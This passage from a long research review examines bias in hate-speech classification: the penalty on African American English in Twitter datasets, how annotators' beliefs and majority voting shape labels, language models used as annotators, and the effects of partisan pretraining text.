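Sap and colleagues used the dialect model to examine two sets of tweets that many researchers had used to train classifiers. The first, from 2017, has 24,783 tweets found by searching for terms from a list of hate speech. Paid online annotators labelled 77% of them offensive, 6% hate speech and 17% neither. The second, from 2018, has 99,996 tweets labelled abusive, hateful, spam or normal, and a larger share of them was sampled at random. Tweets with higher AAE scores tended to be labelled offensive in the first set and abusive in the second. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.355, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

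The researchers then trained a classifier on each set and counted its errors on tweets held back for testing.

| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 data: other tweets marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 data: offensive or hateful tweets marked as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 2018 data: other tweets marked abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 data: abusive, hateful or spam tweets marked normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

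The classifiers were five or six times as likely to wrongly apply the main negative label to a tweet in AAE as to one in white-aligned English, and about seven times as likely to miss a bad tweet in white-aligned English as one in AAE. The first row differs slightly from the false positive rate used so far, because "other tweets" includes hate speech that the classifier put in the milder category.

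To rule out mistakes by the dialect model, Sap and colleagues also ran the classifiers on tweets by the survey participants, of whom 374 had said they were Black and about 3,180 that they were white. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave Black authors' tweets an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for white authors' tweets. The other classifier's average probabilities for "abusive" were 10.8% and 7.4%. Both averages were about 1.5 times as high for Black authors, compared with about twice as high for AAE when the researchers grouped tweets by inferred dialect. One would expect a smaller gap by race if many Black participants write in AAE only some of the time. Perspective's toxicity scores also correlated with being a Black author, but only very slightly (0.04).

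### The same pattern in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a broader comparison. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. (Davidson and Weber had helped to compile the 2017 dataset.) The team applied all five classifiers to tweets by users with consistently high AAE scores, here called Black-aligned, and to tweets by users with consistently high scores for white-aligned English.

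| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
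| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Racism in the first dataset was the only label more common for white-aligned tweets, and it was very rare for both groups. That dataset is also a weak basis for any conclusion, because one user wrote 99% of its racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of its sexist ones. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the second dataset, and a classifier trained on their labels still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

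These rates show how often tweets were flagged, not how often the flags were wrong, and the two groups use some words at different rates. The n-word with the "-a" ending appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on tweets containing each word. Most gaps narrowed, though many remained. The classifier trained on the 2018 data flagged over 99% of tweets with either word as "hateful" or "abusive" in both groups, which left almost no room for a gap in the combined rate.

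But those two words cannot account for most of the overall difference. The classifier trained on the 2017 data flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of white-aligned ones. Without the tweets that contain either word, the rates would still be at least 18% for Black-aligned tweets and at most 8% for white-aligned ones. Sap and colleagues found a similar result when they dropped all tweets containing a given word, one word at a time. Nearly all the correlations between AAE and the labels remained. The exception was the "hateful" label in the 2018 data, where dropping tweets with the n-word cut the correlation from 0.141 to 0.047.

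### Profanity, grammar and subject matter

Profanity as a whole might explain the penalty, though no single word does. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) used software to replace the swear words in about 6,000 high-scoring AAE tweets with milder ones, such as "butt" for "ass" and "man" for the n-word. They ran both versions through two BERT-based classifiers trained on the 2017 and 2018 data.

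| | Original tweets flagged | Reworded tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 data (offensive or hate speech) | 99% | 66% |
| 2018 data (abusive or hateful) | 96% | 57% |

Removing the swear words eliminated a third of the flags from one classifier and two fifths from the other. The cause of the remaining flags is less clear. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 rewordings by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Nobody had labelled the tweets, so some may also be real insults, such as "Brittany dry butt", which both classifiers flagged with either noun.

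Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the profanity experiment without access to the original code. They also found that rewording reduced the flags, but how much depended heavily on which substitutes they chose. The figures of a third and two fifths are therefore rough.

Harris and colleagues also tested whether grammar affected the classifier's decisions. The classifier trained on the 2017 data marked 28.5% of 50,000 AAE tweets as offensive. It marked 27.9% of those with markers such as the habitual "be" and 28.7% of those with forms such as "ain't". These similar rates suggest that grammar matters little, but a comparison among AAE tweets can't reveal a penalty that applies equally to all of them. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing AAE sentences with standard equivalents.

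Speakers of AAE might also tweet about different things. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted about 75,000 tweets from the 2018 data into 30 topics by which words occur together. Most topics, including weather and the war in Syria, had little or no connection with AAE. The exception was a cursing topic that included "ass", the b-word and the n-word. Among tweets labelled abusive, this topic made up more than half of the content of those with an AAE score of about 0.8.

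A second cursing topic, which mixed personal attacks with angry outbursts and pornography, was less common in abusive tweets with high AAE scores. The AAE tweets are therefore distinguished by their style of swearing rather than their subject. Davidson and Bhattacharya doubted that the most typical tweets in the first topic, such as a complaint about "dusty ass mississippi", were meant as abuse. They also warned that the dialect model may rely on the same words that offend annotators, which would exaggerate the link between AAE and abuse in all of this research.

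### Are the labels right?

If AAE tweets broke the rules more often, base rates alone would explain some of these gaps. Nobody knows the true base rates for ordinary tweets. Sap and colleagues assumed they are equal, and said that testing this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms. Davidson and colleagues expected more racist and hateful language in white-aligned tweets, because Black Americans are often its targets.

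The classifier trained on the 2017 data was wrong about 5.7% of AAE tweets. It marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, so tweets without that label can have been at most 12% of the AAE total (5.7 ÷ 46.3). Annotators must have labelled at least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test set offensive. Under Chouldechova's identity, a classifier with a precision of 95% and a miss rate of 2% has a false positive rate of 5% when half of the items are harmful, but 38% when 88% are. If the labels are right, the high base rate among AAE tweets could account for much of the gap between 46.3% and 9.0%.

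To test the labels, Sap and colleagues had online workers relabel 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race, guessed from the dialect. The first group judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Workers said the tweet offended them personally in 26.9%, 23.2% and 18.0% of answers, respectively, but only the effect of showing race was statistically significant for this question.

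The wording of the tweets did not change, so part of the original judgement must have come from what the workers assumed about the speaker. But the experiment changed more than the workers' picture of the author. The instructions for the second and third groups also told them that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or among Black speakers, which for many tweets comes close to giving the answer. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. And about three quarters of them were white, so the lower figures are not the verdict of AAE speakers either. (Annotators' own beliefs affect their labels too, as the next section describes.)

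The experiment casts doubt on the original labels as a standard. If they wrongly mark many harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the actual false positive rate for AAE could be higher than 46.3%.

Treating the disputed words as harmless would not solve the problem, because a white user might direct the n-word at a Black user. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do in that case, when the text alone may not show the users' races.

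### Scarcity or mislabelling

English has more training data than any other language. Sabadin and colleagues therefore argue that if classifiers misread a variety of English, a shortage of data cannot be the only cause, and what classifiers learn from the data must also contribute. This does not quite follow, because a language can have plenty of text while one of its dialects has very little, and AAE is rare in pretraining text. Kim and colleagues' safety-filter experiment showed that a dialect's absence can cause a penalty even when every label is correct.

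The Twitter datasets are better evidence, because AAE was not scarce in them. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes that Black Americans were markedly over-represented among early Twitter users. According to Davidson and colleagues, AAE was also over-represented in the 2017 data, because some of the search terms were common among its speakers. Yet the classifier trained on that dataset had the largest gaps of the five. The dataset was short of AAE tweets labelled harmless, which made up at most 12% of its AAE tweets by the calculation above. This shortage comes partly from searching for tweets with slurs and partly from annotators misjudging the tweets collected, but the published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

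A shortage of AAE in training data can also cause errors in language identification. Blodgett and colleagues tested langid.py, a program that identifies the language of a text and was trained on sources such as Wikipedia. It classified 13.2% of tweets by AAE users as not English, compared with 7.6% for users of white-aligned English. Nearly all of these tweets were English. When the researchers supplemented langid.py with their own model, which was trained on tweets, the share of high-scoring AAE tweets recognised as English rose from 80.1% to 99.5%. Adding suitable data was enough for this task because annotators have no reason to mistake an AAE tweet for another language, whereas they can easily misjudge whether it is offensive.

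Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested the role of labels more directly in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), using the 2018 data. They had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label to harmless if a classifier considered the translation harmless. A model trained on the corrected labels associated AAE with toxicity less strongly, and relabelling reduced this bias more than the methods they tried that left the labels unchanged. Zhou and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and some of the new labels are probably wrong, since translation can remove an insult as well as the dialect. Still, the penalty shrank even though the tweets were the same, which is hard to explain if scarcity was the only cause.

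### Language models

Recent research on AAE has examined whether moderation systems flag it, what language models associate with the people who write it, and how chatbots answer them. A bad result on one of these is not evidence of a bad result on another.

There is little evidence on how newer moderation systems treat AAE. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) used toxic-bert, an open classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, to score 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The study assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, so it does not measure false positives, and toxic-bert is an old design that its developers have replaced. Kim and colleagues (2026) tested existing filters and found that they differed in how they treated AAE.

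The best-known work on stereotypes is by Hofmann and colleagues (2024). *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises them as finding that language models were comparatively positive about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. The contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. That training had apparently taught the models what not to write about a named group without changing how they judged its speech.

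That comparison left open whether the models were reacting to race or to the low prestige of the dialect. A study by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, reported in Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (November 2026), was designed to separate the two. They wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, assess the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how strongly each model linked the writers with words such as "reliable" or "shady". Over half a million scores showed that the models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. This matters for a landlord who uses such a model to screen applicants, but it does not show that the model would remove an applicant's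 posts.

Haq and Saldías found that AAE had the opposite effect on chatbots' answers from the one it has in moderation. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to complete Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user claimed to be Black. When the user wrote the request in AAE without stating a race, the models almost never refused, and their answers were closer to the original text but more negative in tone. Haq and Saldías suspect that safety training teaches models to respond to explicit identity words but not to dialect. However, the study represented AAE with a single reworded instruction beginning with "Yo", so the models may have been responding to its casual tone.

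## Whose judgements the labels record

Developers usually ask several people to label each post and keep the majority's answer. This removes careless mistakes, but it also removes judgements that few annotators share. Suppose 20% of a pool of annotators would recognise a certain kind of post as harmless, and a platform draws five annotators at random for each post. The label is "harmless" only if at least three of the five belong to that 20%, and the chance of that is 5.8%.

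| Share of the pool that judges the post harmless | Wins in panels of 3 | Wins in panels of 5 | Wins in panels of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |

Larger panels normally make labels more reliable, but here they make the minority's answer rarer still.

If the classifier cannot tell these posts apart, it gives each one a score of about 0.94, because 94% of their labels are "harmful". A platform with a threshold of 0.9 then flags them all, including the 6% labelled harmless. If the developers had trained the classifier on every individual answer instead, the score would be 0.80 and the platform would flag none.

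The arithmetic is the same whether the minority is right or wrong. The 20% may be the only annotators who understand a dialect, or they may see nothing wrong with racist jokes. It therefore matters which annotators disagree with each other and what they disagree about.

### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies of how American annotators' identities and beliefs relate to their ratings. In the first, 641 people rated 15 posts: five that were racist towards Black people, five in AAE and five with ordinary swearing. They also answered questions about their attitudes, including a scale that measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with the ratings of the racist posts.

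| Annotator's trait | Rating of offensiveness | Rating of racism |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that offensive speech should be free from censorship | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

A correlation of −0.57 means that scores for racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between annotators in how racist they considered these posts. The annotators' own race accounted for much less. Black annotators gave the posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5 and white annotators 3.59, a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

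For the AAE posts, the links with beliefs were weak. Racist beliefs had a correlation of only 0.09 with rating the posts as racist, and no trait significantly predicted how offensive people found them. The second study was closer to ordinary annotation: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Some of its AAE posts contained swearing or slurs. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did, and the difference in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts with the "-a" form of the n-word.

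Sap and colleagues expected white annotators to rate AAE more harshly than Black annotators would, but found no significant difference in either study. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore do less to correct the labels on AAE than one would expect. However, both studies compared annotators by race, not by whether they spoke AAE.

The researchers also compared the annotators' ratings with Perspective's scores. For racist posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

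### Training on one group's labels

If annotators disagree along group lines, a classifier trained on one group's labels might serve that group best. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Like trainer, like bot?*, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten people had rated the toxicity of each comment, and there were about twice as many male annotators as female. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on an equal mix, then tested each classifier against all three kinds of ratings.

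Classifiers trained on men's labels missed 58% of the comments that women labelled toxic, and those trained on women's labels missed 57%. For comments that men labelled toxic, the figures were 54% and 53%. The miss rate changed by four percentage points depending on whose labels counted as correct, but by only one depending on whose labels were used for training. Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives by women's standards, but their figures show more misses and similar false positive rates.

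One possible reason is that women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, which makes their collective judgement harder to predict. Classifiers trained on the equal mix caught more toxic comments by every standard. The researchers chose gender mainly because the data made it easy to study, and did not aim to draw general conclusions about men and women.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied judgements about fairness instead of toxicity. They picked 1,500 pairs of similar comments that mention different groups, such as two religions, choosing pairs that had divided earlier annotators. They then asked 1,000 annotators whether it would be unfair to delete one comment in a pair but not the other. Annotators gave their own view and also guessed the average American's.

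The table gives the first group's odds of accepting unequal treatment relative to the second group's. An odds ratio of 0.85 means that if 50% of the second group accepts it, about 46% of the first group does. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Groups compared | Own view | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 and over / younger | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| Independents / Democrats | 0.81* | 0.68* |
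| Republicans / Democrats | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High-school education / bachelor's degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| White / non-white | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| LGBTQ+ / other | 0.94 | 1.25* |

Race and LGBTQ+ identity predicted only annotators' guesses about what the average American thinks, not their own opinions. LGBTQ+ annotators' own views were close to other people's, but they were more likely to think that the average American would accept unequal treatment. Asking annotators to answer for the typical user therefore does not produce a neutral label. In this study, it brought out more differences between groups than asking for their own opinions did.

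Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict the guesses. As in the gender experiment, training on a group's own labels did not reliably produce the best classifier for predicting them. On non-white annotators' labels, classifiers trained on white annotators' labels had an accuracy of 58.4%, while those trained on non-white annotators' labels had 55.6%. This measure averages the accuracy for the two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers suggest that differences in the amount of data, or in how much the members of each group agree with one another, may explain the result.

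They also combined the classifiers trained on separate groups into an ensemble, which gives each classifier one vote however many annotators supplied its labels. They compared it with a single classifier trained on all the labels. The ensemble was significantly more accurate for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none.

The gains may have come from combining several classifiers rather than from weighting them equally. Combining classifiers often improves accuracy whatever data each one learned from, and large groups gained as well as small ones. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% on non-white annotators' labels and from 63.0% to 68.4% on white annotators' labels, so the gap between them grew. The most striking gain, from 44.7% to 54.8%, was for non-white Republican women aged 38 and over, but that group had only five annotators.

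### How little demographics predict

Groups can differ on average even when those differences reveal little about any one member. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership improves a model's predictions once it has learned from a person's earlier answers. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans to train a model that predicts each annotator's answers separately. They then added components to the model that were shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes.

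The model predicted labels no better with the annotators' real groups than with random ones. For women, its F1 score was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones. But Orlikowski and colleagues did not include race, and they used a broad mix of comments. They expect group membership to help more when the comments are about the annotators' own groups.

A person's past answers may also already provide any information their gender would add. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, therefore tested predictions for people who were not in the model's training data, using five datasets with 2,614 annotators. This time they included race, along with age, gender and education. Adding these traits barely improved on a model given only the text. The traits did help for annotators who were in the training data, but mainly when a person's combination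 of traits was unique and so identified them. Giving the model an identification number for each annotator helped much more.

Studies that measure the sources of variation in labels also find that most of it comes from the text. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variation in sexism labels to the tweets and the other 8% to demographics and unexplained error combined.

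Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, tested whether the link between a comment's wording and its hate score depended on the annotator's race. They used 44,813 ratings of comments aimed at people of colour from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which includes information about its annotators. The link did depend on race, but this dependence accounted for only 1.9% of the variation left unexplained by the wording and each racial group's average rating, or less than 1% of the total variation. White annotators gave slightly higher hate scores on average.

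White annotators seemed to respond more to explicit words of attack, and annotators of colour more to material that depends on context. This contrast is tentative because the themes changed when the researchers used a different method of turning words into numbers. Both methods average the numbers for the words in a comment and ignore word order, so they could miss disagreements about how a word is used. The researchers also treated ratings by the same person as independent, which makes the results look more statistically certain than they are.

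Despite these results, ignoring who the annotators are can still cause harm. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 posts contain a reclaimed slur. A group that makes up 10% of annotators considers all 200 harmless, everyone else considers them harmful, and all annotators agree about the other 9,800. Knowing who belongs to the group would improve the prediction of only 0.2% of individual answers. Yet panels of five, deciding by majority vote, would label more than 99% of the 200 posts harmful. If members of the group wrote most of those posts, they would suffer most of the harm.

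### What a quota can change

Recruiting by quota means reserving places for members of particular groups. Whether this changes the labels depends on how strongly group membership predicts the judgement. Suppose again that a group makes up 10% of the pool, and that a fifth of annotators outside it judge a certain kind of post harmless. The table shows how often panels of five judge such posts harmless, with and without reserved places.

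| Share of the group that judges the post harmless | Random panel | One reserved seat | Three reserved seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 15% | 65% |
| 30% | 7% | 7% | 11% |

Reserving one seat on the panel for a group has little effect on the labels, even when the group's members nearly all agree, because the person in that seat still needs two others to vote the same way. Reserving three seats changes most of the labels if the group's members nearly all agree, but few if their views are much like other people's. A demographic quota combined with a majority vote can therefore make a panel look diverse while leaving the labels almost unchanged.

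Recruiting annotators for what the task requires, such as fluency in a dialect or familiarity with a reclaimed term, would be more effective than filling demographic quotas. In their second study, Sap and colleagues replaced their full questionnaires about beliefs with one question per attitude, which suggests that a brief check is practical. Quotas are still useful for auditing, because auditors need enough annotators from a group to find out whether its members disagree with the majority.

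Mixing political views on a panel may help, but the evidence is weak. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (2023), Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues asked 468 online workers to decide whether posts were political, not whether they were toxic. The posts came from accounts in a Russian disinformation campaign, and two members of the research team supplied the correct answers. Individual workers correctly classified 69% to 73% of posts from accounts aimed at liberals and 83% to 84% of those from accounts aimed at conservatives.

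Small teams that decided by majority vote were no more precise than individual workers and missed more political posts. The researchers also tried a "one-yes" rule, which counts a post as political if at least one team member says so. Under this rule, a politically mixed team had more than twice a uniform team's odds of answering correctly, and the difference in accuracy between liberal and conservative content shrank.

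However, the published figures do not fit the rule. If one yes is enough for a team to label a post political, the team should miss no more political posts than its average member. Yet the reported miss rate rose from about a third for individuals to about 60% for teams. The comparison also does not adjust for team size, although a team of three is more likely to be mixed than a team of two. The finding needs to be replicated before a platform uses it to design its panels.

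### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label text, which raises the question of whose judgements the models reproduce. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models with human annotators who had rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The study scored, from 0 to 1, how closely a model's probabilities for the five possible ratings matched the distribution of ratings within each demographic group.

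When the models weren't told whom to imitate, they came closest to white and college-educated annotators. In models trained to follow instructions, the average gap between white and Black annotators was 0.047, equivalent to moving almost a fifth of the model's probability one step further along the five-point scale. Part of the gap arises because some groups had fewer annotators per text. Correcting for this reduced the gap but didn't change the order of the groups for the instruction-trained models.

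Telling a model to answer as a member of a group can make its ratings match that group's less closely. For Black annotators, the instruction reduced the match by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instruction calls up a stereotype of the group as easily offended. In versions of the models without instruction training, it improved the match for every group.

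Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) are less worried in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They compared GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with human labels from four datasets. The probability that a model agreed with an annotator stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every demographic group. How much annotators disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

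The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Using the same collections of offensiveness and politeness ratings, both found models closer to white annotators. But on a third dataset, which covers toxicity, Brown and colleagues found models closer to non-white annotators, so the direction of the skew depends partly on the dataset. A small average difference could also conceal a large one on a few kinds of post, as in the example of the 200 slurs.

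Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, report that four small models were furthest from young men from Sub-Saharan Africa, although this was the largest group in the dataset, with 169 annotators. They take this as evidence that recruiting more people from a group is not enough to align models with it. But the models had not been trained on these annotators' labels, so the size of the group could not have influenced them. The result was also less consistent when the researchers profiled the models on the dataset the annotators had labelled, as one of the four then came closer to these men than to most other groups.

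### Disagreeing about the rule

A platform can enforce only one rule, however many opinions its annotators have. But annotators can disagree about what the rule should be or about whether a post breaks it, and these two kinds of disagreement call for different responses.

People disagree about what the rule should be. For *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (2026), Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling for the punishment of "those filthy animals", varying the target by ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Support for removing the post or suspending the account ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. In every country, support was higher among people who put protection from harm ahead of free speech. The gap in support between the two ends of the scale measuring this priority ranged from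 11 percentage points in Slovakia to 30 in Sweden and the United States.

If annotators simply followed these preferences, majority voting would make the platform's rule depend on where it hired them. For the same post, a majority of five random Americans would favour removal 61% of the time, and a majority of five random French people 96% of the time. The platform should set its rule in a written policy that people can read and challenge, and annotators should apply that policy even if they would have preferred a different one.

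The other kind of disagreement has a correct answer. Under Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs, a reviewer who removes a proud use of "chamar" has made a mistake, even if four colleagues agree. An annotator who knows how Dalits use the word has better evidence than the others, and counting votes discards that evidence. Giving that annotator's answer more weight makes the existing rule more likely to protect the people it was meant for, without creating a special rule for Dalits.

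Some instructions blur the distinction. The Wikipedia annotators, for example, had to judge whether a comment would make *them* leave the discussion. Two people can give different answers and both be right, so the majority's answer depends on who was asked. Giving annotators a definite policy instead can help. When Thebault-Spieker and colleagues asked workers only whether a post was political, precision was 72% for Democrats, 81% for Republicans and 63% for everyone else. Among workers who received Twitter's written policy, it was between 78% and 81% for all three groups.

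Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets with detailed written definitions still show bias against AAE. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: poor instructions or careless work, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. To separate them, a platform could ask annotators what a post means, whether it breaks the written rule, and whether the rule should allow it. If they disagree about the meaning, the platform needs more context or people who know the language variety. If they agree about the meaning but not about whether the post breaks the rule, the rule needs clearer wording. If they disagree only about whether the rule should allow the post, the label can stand, and the people who write the policy should resolve the disagreement.

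## Political viewpoints

Annotators' politics can affect a classifier through its labels, but a language model is trained on a great deal of political writing before anyone labels an example. If little of that writing comes from one side, a classifier built on the model might treat that side's ordinary arguments as signs of abuse. The experiments closest to testing this have varied the slant of the text, not the amount from each side.

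### Training on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, started from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. They gave copies of it extra pretraining on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit forums or right-leaning Reddit forums. They first removed passages that a hate-speech classifier labelled hateful, so that any effect would come from ordinary political writing. They then trained each copy to detect hate speech and, separately, to detect misinformation, using the same labelled examples for every copy.

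The extra text changed how the models answered political questions. The researchers used the Political Compass, a test of 62 statements that scores people from −10 to 10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most other shifts were small, and longer training on more partisan text did not push the model to the extremes.

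The effect on hate-speech detection was much weaker. The four copies' accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%. The table shows their scores out of 100 for each target group.

| Target | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
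| Jews | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| Asian people | 91.6 | 90.7 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Latino people | 91.3 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

For nine of the ten targets, the best and worst copies differed by less than two points. The copies trained on left-leaning text averaged about 1.5 points higher on hate against Black, Latino and LGBTQ+ people. Those trained on right-leaning text scored about 0.9 points higher on hate against white people and Christians, though for Christians the whole advantage came from the copy trained on news.

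Feng and colleagues conclude that right-leaning models also tend to be better at detecting hate against men, but their figures are mixed. The copy trained on right-leaning news had the highest score for men, and the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit text had the lowest. Some of the one-point differences may be chance, since the overall scores have margins of error of up to 0.7 points and the scores for individual targets have no margins at all. Scores varied more by target than by training text. For example, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored six points higher on hate against Asian people than on hate against men.

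Partisan text had a larger effect on misinformation detection. The original RoBERTa was 88.8% accurate, compared with 88.6% for the copy trained on left-leaning news and 86.0% for the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit. Models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with misinformation from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. Models trained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

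For example, the models gave different answers on two statements that the dataset labels as false. Only the right-leaning models accepted a statement repeating Donald Trump's claim that crime was reaching record levels, and only the left-leaning models accepted one quoting Bernie Sanders on water prices in Flint, Michigan.

These results show that training on slanted text can make a classifier less likely to flag one side's false claims. They do not show that scarce training data has this effect, because the partisan collections were about the same size and RoBERTa had already been trained on a wide range of text. The hate-speech scores depend on who is attacked, not who is writing, so a lower score for hate against Christians does not mean that the model flags more harmless posts by Christians or conservatives.

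### How much text each side supplies

A separate question is whether right-leaning text is scarce in real training data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined the data behind three open language models. They took large random samples of English documents, excluding code and mathematics, from four pretraining collections and two post-training collections. Post-training is the later stage in which a model learns from example conversations and from people's preferences between answers. Two other language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

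| Collection (model) | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example conversations (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
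| Preference data (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The shares are approximate. On news articles labelled by people, the method identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so it may underestimate the left-leaning share. It also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. This error rate is probably lower for most web pages, which are less political than news articles, but when about 95% of a collection is neutral, even a low error rate adds many documents to the political columns. The direction of the imbalance is more certain. When Ceron and colleagues instead counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning, they found the same direction in all three pretraining collections they checked.

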